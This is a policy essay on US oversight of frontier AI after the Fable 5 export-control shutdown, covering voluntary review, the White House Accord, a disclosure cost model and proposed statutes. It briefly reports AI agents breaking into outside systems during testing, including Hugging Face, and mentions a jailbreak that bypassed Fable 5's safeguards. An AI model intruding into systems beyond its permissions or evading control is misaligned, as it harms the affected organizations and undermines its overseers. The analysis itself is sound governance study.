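The White House planned to show the framework only to participating companies, as Axios first reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Industry sources told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might not opt in to the voluntary scheme because they knew too little about it. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons for limiting access.

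People who rarely agree about AI regulation disliked the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know its contents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the decision "baffling". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on September 9, asked him to publish the framework and develop it openly.

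The government has a fair case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret, but a much weaker one for hiding who reviews a model, how long they have, and what they may ask for afterward. A small developer needs all of those details to decide whether to take part, and a foreign intelligence service would learn little from them. No published account describes what happens after a bad result under the framework, and companies that were not briefed cannot find out.

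### The White House Accord

By September, the government had a different problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

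- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor** or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
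- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

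A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair. Although nobody can enforce the developers' promise in court, the task force told them in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

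The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, after meeting the task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

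These deadlines are easier to meet than they sound. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and meet its deadline before anyone had examined a model. The standards are also "internal", so a company may pay an auditor to check it against rules it wrote itself. That would still be useful if the company published the rules and the results, but the announced deadlines don't require this.

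### Audits and government testing

The accord is separate from review before release, though both are voluntary and involve many of the same companies. It doesn't give the government access to any models, so a company could meet every deadline in the accord and launch its next model without showing it to any official. A company could also give CAISI early access to every model without having an outside auditor. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not one of the accord's six signatories, which include Meta and Nvidia. Neither of those two was among the five developers in CAISI's 2024 and May 2026 announcements.

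| Arrangement | What the developer provides | For how long | Who examines it | After a bad result | What the government offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | New models, often with reduced safeguards | No limit announced | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Voluntary improvements | Expert testing and feedback |
| June 2 order and August framework | Closed models near launch | Up to 30 days, then a trusted-partner stage of no fixed length | Several agencies; the NSA decides which models are covered | No published procedure | Confidentiality and a joint choice of early partners |
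| GPT-5.6 request | Early access to the model and the names of its first customers | About a month of previews, then 13 days of limited release | Several parts of the government | A longer wait for general release, presumably | Support for a wider launch if no concerns arose |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight, but no model | No end date | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The company fixes the problem and its board committee checks | No specific benefit |

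Officials designed the June order for a model that is about to be released and might help people attack computers. The accord covers a wider range of risks, and it applies to training as well as deployment. It was more relevant to the summer's break-ins, which happened while companies were testing their models, because a review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent them.

An auditor would have been less useful in the dispute over Fable 5. It could have checked whether the classifiers worked as Anthropic claimed, but officials wanted to know what hostile intelligence services might do with the model if the classifiers failed. The NSA knows far more about that than a private auditor does. Under the accord, the auditor would also have reported to Anthropic's board, and officials would have depended on the company to show them the findings.

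## Whether the order made voluntary review more or less credible

Review before release works only if developers choose to show officials models that the officials might then restrict. After June 12, a developer deciding whether to take part had to guess whether the government would act against it if it declined, and whether the government would leave it alone if it took part.

"Credibility" can refer to a government's threats or to its assurances, and developers can easily believe one without the other. Lutnick's order made the threat far more believable but probably made the assurance less so, although the major developers kept taking part.

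### Threats and assurances

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why a threat needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes he won't be shot once he does.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that people can make a promise believable by giving up the freedom to break it, for example by signing a contract that a court will enforce. The government kept that freedom in Trump's June 2 order, which disclaims any licensing requirement but leaves the Commerce Department's export powers intact and gives developers nothing they can enforce.

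In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend that a regulator start with persuasion and, if the company keeps resisting, move up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking its license. The regulator should return to milder measures when the company cooperates. They warn that a regulator whose only penalty is closing the business makes a weak threat, because everyone knows the regulator will rarely dare to use it.

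BIS has now shown that it will use a drastic measure on a very popular product. But officials went from a request to a worldwide license requirement within a day, without trying a fine or partial restriction first. Another developer couldn't tell from this how much disagreement officials would tolerate before imposing a similar requirement.

Political scientists call the threat of law behind an industry's self-regulation the "shadow of hierarchy". Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl discuss it in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008). The idea is that companies regulate themselves more seriously when they expect legislation if they don't. This gives the administration a better argument than many of its critics acknowledge, because a scheme without a threat might attract only developers with nothing to hide. But the threat in this literature is usually a law covering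 a whole industry, which gives competitors a reason to hold one another to the rules. An is-informed letter restricts one company, and its competitors may gain customers as a result.

Some evidence from pollution control suggests that threats and assurances both encourage companies to report voluntarily. *Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) studied a program in which the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report if the authorities had recently taken enforcement measures against them or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The comparison is imperfect, since a factory that reports a spill usually knows which rule it broke, while a developer that submits a model for review hasn't broken any.

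If an exporter reports its own violation, BIS counts the report in the company's favor when setting the penalty. BIS has made no comparable public promise to developers who show a model to CAISI.

### When sharing pays

A simple mathematical model shows why the assurance matters so much. Suppose sharing an AI model early places a burden *c* on a developer, which covers staff time, delay and the risk of a leak. An order like the one in June would cause it a loss *L*. The probability of an order is *q1* if the developer shares and *q0* if it doesn't.

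On average, staying away costs *q0* × *L*, and sharing costs *c* + *q1* × *L*. If the developer cares only about these costs, sharing pays only when

*c* < (*q0* − *q1*) × *L*

The table uses *L* = 100 and *c* = 2. All the figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Situation | *q0* | *q1* | Cost of staying away | Cost of sharing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
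| Sharing lowers the risk | 0.10 | 0.04 | 10 | 6 | Sharing, by 4 |
| Sharing makes no difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 12 | Staying away, by 2 |
| The risk triples for everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30 | 32 | Staying away, by 2 |
| Sharing raises the risk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10 | 17 | Staying away, by 7 |

A threat encourages sharing only if sharing lowers the risk. When the risk triples for everyone, whether or not they share, developers are much more frightened but have no more reason to share. With *q0* at 0.10, sharing is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below 0.08.

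If disclosure itself draws officials' attention to a model, a harsher penalty discourages disclosure, and a government would get more of it by threatening a lighter one. Doubling *L* to 200 in the last row raises the cost of staying away to 20 and the cost of sharing to 32, so the gap grows from 7 to 12.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell reached a related conclusion in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). An enforcer can get lawbreakers to report themselves by charging them slightly less than the penalty they would expect, on average, if they kept quiet, as long as they believe they will get the discount.

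The model leaves out two reasons to share. First, developers get expert testing and an early idea of what worries officials. If that is worth 3 to a developer and sharing costs 2, the developer gains 1 even if sharing doesn't change the risk of an order. Second, review may lead officials to impose any restriction before launch, when it does less damage. If an order at that stage costs 60 instead of 100, and its probability stays at 0.10, the expected cost is 8 with sharing and 10 without. A developer might therefore share with a government it doesn't trust at all.

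### Anthropic's earlier cooperation

Lutnick restricted Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its launch, even though Anthropic had already cooperated a good deal with the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the US government was among the testers who tried to defeat the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. When the model returned, Anthropic said it had also been working since about late April on the approach behind the June 2 order, with officials from two White House offices, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies.

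Sharing a model with government testers before launch could lower the risk of an order, because the developer can quietly repair any flaws they find. In this case, Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days of the launch, despite extensive testing beforehand. CAISI has only about 30 staff, according to Rasser, so a developer can't count on its review to catch everything that might later alarm another part of the government.

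Sharing could also lower the risk by building trust, so that officials who learn of a flaw call the developer before sending a letter. Officials did call Anthropic first, but a 90-minute deadline doesn't suggest much trust.

One case can't show that cooperation was useless. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for controls before Fable 5 came out, so the order might have come sooner without Anthropic's earlier work. OpenAI also showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch and got a 13-day limited release instead of an order, which is the best evidence that sharing helps. Axios notes that OpenAI called those reviews unsustainable, but they did it much less harm than the shutdown did Anthropic.

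Rasser's conclusion that the episode shows the voluntary approach "failing on its own terms" seems too strong, because the approach in the June 2 order hardly existed yet. Anthropic launched Fable 5 seven days after Trump signed the order, and officials had until August to design the review. The looser cooperation that came before the order is what failed to protect Anthropic.

### The officials' answer

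Officials say that Anthropic's conduct after Amazon's report caused the order. Sacks wrote in a post, quoted in Reece (2026), that the administration was surprised Anthropic had not cooperated with "a reasonable safety request". A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

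If this is right, the assurance still stands, and a developer that takes part and does what officials ask when a flaw turns up has nothing to fear. This position is coherent and resembles the one Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, since the regulator becomes tough only when the company stops cooperating.

It also makes cooperation much more expensive. Taking part now means handing over a model for testing and also withdrawing a product at short notice when officials are worried, even if the company thinks they are mistaken. If taking part makes such a request 15 percentage points more likely, and each withdrawal costs 30, the cost of sharing rises by 4.5, from 2 to 6.5. That exceeds the benefit even in the first row of the table, where sharing lowers the expected loss from an order by 6.

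The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic refused to do, so other developers can't easily learn from its punishment. The lesson is to agree to fix flaws if Anthropic refused to fix one, but to avoid arguing if it only spent a few hours disputing how serious the flaw was. The second lesson would be bad for a safety program that depends on honest technical disagreement. The bipartisan letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked what guidance developers could rely on to judge whether their systems might face similar restrictions.

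The officials' account explains the start of the order better than its length. Anthropic had shut the models down by Friday night, and its technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Part of the delay after that was presumably spent building and testing a new classifier. But nobody outside could tell how long the order would last, so a developer estimating *L* in June would have had little idea whether to plan for a week or a year. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post written two weeks into the shutdown, cites a betting market that gave Fable 5 only about a 30 percent chance of returning to American customers by July 1, the day it did return.

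### Whether disclosure raised the risk

Some of what Anthropic disclosed may have counted against it. Herrera and Nolan cite The Washington Post's report that Anthropic itself told officials it had added about 50 organizations to the Mythos access list they had approved. The disclosure damaged the officials' trust in the company. This seems to fit the last row of the table, where a company volunteers information and ends up worse off.

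Officials probably objected more to what Anthropic had done than to being told about it. If they had discovered the extra names on their own, they would likely have reacted more harshly. The case is therefore only weak evidence that honesty backfires, though it is a reason to ask before expanding access.

Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos became part of the case for restricting the model. The company had spent months warning publicly that Mythos was dangerous. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He then argued that a jailbreak that let people use a cyberweapon had to be serious.

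The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also thinks Anthropic contributed to public anxiety about these models, though it blames regulators for adding to the hype. Another developer might therefore describe its next model more modestly. That would be a loss, because companies' public warnings are one of the main ways outsiders learn what a new model can do. But officials had seen Mythos for themselves, so they would have worried about it even if Anthropic had said less.

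The Atlantic Council concludes that, in general, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. Nothing public shows that a disclosure to CAISI triggered enforcement in June, since the finding came from Amazon and not from CAISI's tests. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave developers a reason to worry when he told Congress in July that assessing models was CAISI's job. A developer could reasonably infer that what CAISI learns in voluntary testing may reach the office that writes the letters.

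Customer contracts may also discourage developers from inviting reviewers in. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to require their suppliers to state that no export-control action is pending or threatened against the model, and to promise prompt notice if one begins. These clauses are sensible for a buyer, but a developer that signed them might have to tell its customers as soon as a reviewer mentioned export controls.

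### Kessler's answer to Bera

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared statement for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's July 14 hearing, Kessler (2026) described the mission of BIS as safeguarding "the crown jewels of the American economy". Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but questioned whether the government had the authority to compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that any company straying from the June order's pathway now knows that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models, S&P Global reported.

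Kessler tried to get companies to follow the review pathway by making it less voluntary. In the model's terms, he was trying to raise *q0*, which applies to companies that don't follow the pathway. Like Schelling's gunman, who told the man what would happen if he moved but not if he stood still, Kessler said nothing in S&P Global's account about lowering *q1* for companies that do follow it.

It would have been irresponsible for BIS to promise not to act on a review's findings, because a review might uncover a model that could shut down a power grid. But Kessler could have offered something smaller, such as time to repair a flaw before BIS sent any letter.

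Kessler's threat is also legally weak, because declining a voluntary review is not one of the grounds for an is-informed letter. BIS would still have to find that the model itself posed one of the risks in its rules. But officials could argue that they can't rule out those risks in a model they have never tested, and a court could barely review the finding, so most companies' lawyers would take the threat seriously.

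R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June 12 directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". That overstates the directive, which covered one company and arrived after the launch. The description fits Kessler's answer better, because he was speaking about every developer and attached a penalty to a pathway Trump had called voluntary.

### Unequal treatment

Critics also complained that the government had singled Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and EFF made the same objection. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials pick favorites for personal and political reasons.

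If that suspicion is correct, favored and disfavored companies both have less reason to share. A company on good terms with the White House might face a risk of 0.02 if it doesn't share and 0.01 if it does, while one on bad terms might face 0.30 and 0.29. In both cases sharing lowers the expected loss by only 1 and costs 2. The disfavored company would do better to spend the money on lobbying, since most of its risk comes from its poor standing with the White House.

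*The Shift*, an analysis by the security research company Recorded Future, offers a political and a strategic explanation for the order. The political explanation is that the government may have wanted to show it would not tolerate pushback from the private sector. The strategic one is that officials may have wanted to stop rivals from copying an American model. The analysis adds that neither explanation helps a company predict the next order as long as the government does not disclose its reasons.

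Officials said they were concerned about models at the level of Mythos, and they asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model they thought was comparable. Capability therefore seems to have mattered, not only which company made the model. OpenAI agreed to the request and hadn't yet launched its model, which may explain why it never got a letter.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was far more serious than anything Amazon got Fable 5 to do, but no export-control letter to OpenAI has become public. A letter would have done little about an unreleased model with no customers abroad. Even so, a developer comparing the two cases would struggle to tell how serious a problem has to be before the government acts.

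### What Anthropic promised on June 30

Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick recorded three commitments from the company: to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked, to help officials develop protocols and standards for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

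Anthropic had made part of this promise earlier. In the June 26 letter that Axios saw, Lutnick acknowledged that the company had committed to work on protocols, standards and releases for the two restricted models. Four days later, the commitment also covered future models, which Commerce had never restricted.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of four commitments on June 30. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals but didn't say which were which, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on what the company was already doing.

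| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Expanded early access, for designated officials, to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards; Anthropic staff to work alongside the evaluators | Mostly the scale, since the government had tested its models before release for nearly two years and had tried Fable 5's safeguards |
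| Information about safeguards | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse; new safeguards for officials to test; threat reports before publication; a part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws | Probably most of it as a standing promise; the June 2 order that provides for the clearinghouse was only four weeks old |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, a significant amount of computing power, and help from its safety experts | The teams and the larger scale of the work |
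| A common standard | Work with officials and competitors on a shared voluntary standard; tests and tools that the government can use across the industry | The offer of tools, perhaps; Anthropic already favored rules for the whole industry |

None of these commitments includes a number. Anthropic didn't say how many days of access officials would get, how much computing power it would set aside, or how quickly it would report a jailbreak. Vague terms often help two sides reach a deal. But Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to adhere to its commitments, and with terms this loose, he could find a breach almost whenever he wanted and Anthropic could deny it almost as easily.

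Lutnick's condition refers to the commitments Anthropic made to the government, but Spencer Fane points out that their specific terms remain undisclosed. It is therefore unclear whether they include all of Anthropic's public promises. If Anthropic cut its computing budget for joint research, it would break a public promise, but perhaps not one that Lutnick was relying on.

### Whether those promises were voluntary

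The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions as reading like "the price of getting back online". Anthropic presented them as deeper collaboration. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can want closer collaboration and also have to agree to it to get its model back online.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) suggests telling an offer from a threat by comparing what is proposed with what would normally have happened. A shopkeeper who sells you a wallet is making an offer, but a thief who demands money to return your own wallet is not, because you would normally have kept it.

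If Lutnick's order was lawful and justified, lifting it in return for commitments was an offer, much like a settlement between a regulator and a company that broke the rules. If the order was unlawful, he was demanding commitments in exchange for something Anthropic was already entitled to. No court ruled on this, but the order fitted both of its legal grounds badly, and the capability that prompted it was available from other models. The second description is therefore closer, though Lutnick may well have believed the danger was real.

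Even without the order, Anthropic would probably have agreed to early access and a common standard. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, which goes further than anything on the June 30 list. A source told Axios that the company had been discussing a formal policy for handling national security concerns before release. It is much less clear that Anthropic would have offered the government its threat reports in advance or a share of its scarce computing power.

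Promises made under pressure can still be useful. Government evaluators who get a model early can learn just as much from it if the developer handed it over reluctantly. But with the order, officials obtained promises in 18 days that they had not obtained in nearly two years of friendly cooperation. They may therefore be more tempted to issue another order the next time they want something, including from a developer that has already shared its model.

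### Whether developers pulled back

Several writers expected the order to discourage developers. Duque (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, argued that other companies might hesitate to trust a promise of light regulation from an administration that uses "the full force of federal power when a company displeases it". The forum post with the betting odds predicted that American developers would slow down because nobody had told them what they could release or even use internally. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile, noting that it was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it wouldn't.

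The major developers didn't behave as these predictions suggest. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing the government's draft framework by late July. According to Nolan, the companies that attended the White House meeting in August agreed to the arrangement. Six companies signed the accord in September. No major lab is known to have withdrawn from government testing since June.

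This is good evidence against the simplest version of the chilling effect, in which developers stop coming. It is much weaker evidence that they trust the government, because they had other reasons to come:

- **Fear.** Recorded Future expects the leading labs to keep coordinating with the government to avoid another surprise export control, and voluntary reviews to become "de facto mandates". A developer that thinks this way believes the threat and may not believe the assurance at all.
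- **Habit.** Participation was already growing before the order. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported on the agreements of May 5, when officials weren't blocking any releases.
- **Commercial advantage.** If smaller labs are right that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval, the large labs gain something from review that has nothing to do with safety or trust.
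- **The summer's break-ins.** After models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' systems, each company had a strong reason to look responsible.
- **The prospect of a law.** Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the September accord legal force. Companies may have joined partly to influence the rules, or to make them seem unnecessary.

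Fear is probably an important part of the explanation, given how closely the GPT-5.6 request followed the order. But the agreements before June show that fear wasn't necessary for an agreement, so intimidation may not explain every later signature.

Counting participants also misses the more likely chilling effect, in which developers still take part but cooperate less. A developer that distrusts officials can sign up, then hand over its model as late as possible, keep the safeguards switched on and answer only the questions it gets. It can also look less hard for problems in its own models, so that it has less to disclose. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing how many days of access each developer gave, and how often it volunteered bad results, before and after June. Nobody has published those figures.

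The break-ins offer rough and mixed evidence of how candid developers still were. Coleman recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and that OpenAI announced five days later that its own system was responsible, so OpenAI spoke only after the victim had made the attack public. OpenAI then brought in three outside organizations to check its findings and publish their own assessments, which a company determined to hide things would not have done, though the details still came out only gradually.

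Anthropic's dealings with Britain are more encouraging. The June order covered foreign governments as well as foreign customers, so British evaluators who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards could no longer use the model. Chatham House warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments need in a crisis. Yet the working relationship evidently survived, as Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July with key cyber safeguards switched off.

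The British case may be weak evidence about trust in Washington, though. The institute in London can't order an American company to take a model off the market, but the department that CAISI belongs to can. Anthropic therefore risks much less by showing a bad result to the institute.

The order's effect on smaller developers is the hardest to judge. The major labs had worked with officials for months or years before June and could ask about the framework in person. A start-up deciding whether to submit its first powerful model can't read the framework's terms. It can see that OpenAI and Anthropic both cooperated, and that OpenAI launched 13 days late while Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days. The start-up would have to guess which of the two it resembled, and would probably find a loss like Anthropic's harder to survive than Anthropic did.

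## Proposals to replace ad hoc orders with a statute

No federal law gives an agency a defined power to block an AI model's release or attach conditions to it, so officials who wanted Fable 5 off the market had to use an export law. Rozenshtein, who thought the letter's legal basis plausible, concluded that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". In a statement on the night of the letter, quoted by S&P Global, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

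Reformers mostly ask for protections that Anthropic didn't get in June. Congress would define how much danger justifies an order, and officials would put their findings in writing. An order would expire unless officials renewed it, and would restrict no more than the danger required. Every developer would face the same test, and a court could review the decision. A published control under the 0Y521 export classification would treat developers equally, but it would cover only exports and leave courts almost no role.

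### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to provide for both evaluating models and acting on the results, by turning CAISI into an independent agency and writing a narrow emergency power for it. In his view, officials would still have to use export law in an emergency if Congress created only an evaluator, and they could act on claims nobody had checked if it created only the power.

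Under his plan, the agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. The June 2 order also sets a 30-day period, but under his plan developers could not decline the review.

If the agency later received a credible report of an acute threat, it would start a 72-hour emergency review. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to get the finding independently validated and explain its decision in a full written determination within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

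Three days seems very short when developers test their own models for months. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one claim against results it already had from the earlier review. His reply is convincing for a report like Amazon's, since testers with the prompts and code could repeat the work quickly, but less so for officials' main worry, which was what else the technique might unlock.

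Rasser proposes four levels of response. He doesn't say which one Fable 5 deserved, so the last column below is only an illustration.

| Finding | Response | What it might have meant for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | The model stays on sale while Anthropic trains a new classifier |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditional deployment, narrower access, more logging | Only verified customers can use it for programming |
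| High-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes | Only approved organizations can use it until Anthropic fixes the flaw |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies | A shutdown, as in June |

On the published evidence, Amazon's finding belongs in the first row, since weaker models produced the same results. Officials would have argued for the third row, because Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model.

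The third row, read literally, covers almost every powerful model, since probably no developer can build safeguards that nobody can bypass. The agency would need to measure how much of the dangerous capability a bypass unlocks. In June, testers could have tried Amazon's technique on difficult flaws that nobody had found. Officials would have had a good case for restricting access if the technique had worked, but a patch would have been enough if it had failed repeatedly.

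If a review had started on Thursday, June 11, when the finding reached senior officials, it would have ended on Sunday. Fable 5 might have stayed on sale until then, which officials were not willing to accept. The written determination would have been due around July 14, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls, so Rasser's deadlines might not have shortened the shutdown. But customers would have known from the start when officials had to justify the order or drop it. The deadlines would also let a developer in the disclosure model estimate its loss much more accurately.

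### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei had asked for a power of this kind on June 10, two days before he received Lutnick's letter. Just Security recounts that his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, he wrote, the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026) compares this to grounding an unsafe airplane.

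Amodei also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein quotes him. Requiring an outside assessment before officials can block a model is one such measure, because they could not act merely because they disliked its developer. This requirement would not have ruled out acting on Amazon's finding, which also came from outside Anthropic. But Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, so it is not really the independent tester Amodei had in mind.

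Anthropic has an obvious interest in the proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The full headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's fears convenient because they "crush his competition". Testing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a company that already tests extensively would have less to change.

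Congress could largely avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Self-interest also explains Anthropic's position less well after June. By then the company had lost its best product to a government order, and it still said the government should be able to block models.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to replace ad hoc orders with a statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced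 the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

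### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Weapon" includes cyber weapons. Trahan's revision may have changed some of these details.

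Because the power covers deployment, the Secretary could use it on a model already on sale. It would work like this:

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. He first has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too imminent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request, and he has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
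3. To keep the restriction, the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of the order within three days and answer any request to lift it within 14. He can also limit an order to certain users or uses, for example by blocking a model's use for security work while leaving it available for everyday tasks.

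The bill would also address a retrained model, such as a hypothetical Fable 5.1, which the June letter might not have covered. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop an independent rival in China.

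Anthropic would have had a reasonable argument that Amazon's finding didn't meet the bill's standard, since the finding fell far short of a billion dollars in damage and GPT-5.5 offered the same help. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less secure, because the bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A Secretary could therefore argue that a rival model's capabilities don't count.

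The procedure might not have made Fable 5 available again any sooner. The June controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45 allowed for a provisional order, and a court generally couldn't review the order during that time. The bill's exception for constitutional claims seems to cover only challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority under it, so a company that thought an order punished it for its speech might have to wait for a final order. Export law already allows it to bring a constitutional claim. But Anthropic would have received a statement of reasons and a description of what it had to fix, which might have shortened the negotiations.

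### Whether the bill would replace the June letter

Of the three proposals, only the FRONTIER Act is known to address the export-control route directly. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July bill's emergency power as the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause makes any other order on that ground unenforceable and lets the developer sue.

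This proposal would stop a Secretary from writing another export-control letter if he gave imminent catastrophe as his reason. But Lutnick's stated reason in June was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. His lawyers could say that this is a different ground, and the developer would then have to argue that officials really thought its model might cause a catastrophe.

The clause covers orders based "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could apply it even if officials labeled the order as something else. The NSA's concerns and the officials' comments about cyberweapons would help a developer in a case like Anthropic's. However, the clause would not cover smaller dangers. Officials would have to follow the full procedure for a model that might kill 50 people, but could still try a private letter for one that might help a spy. The Remote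 Access Security Act, if it also passed, would strengthen the legal basis for such a letter.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

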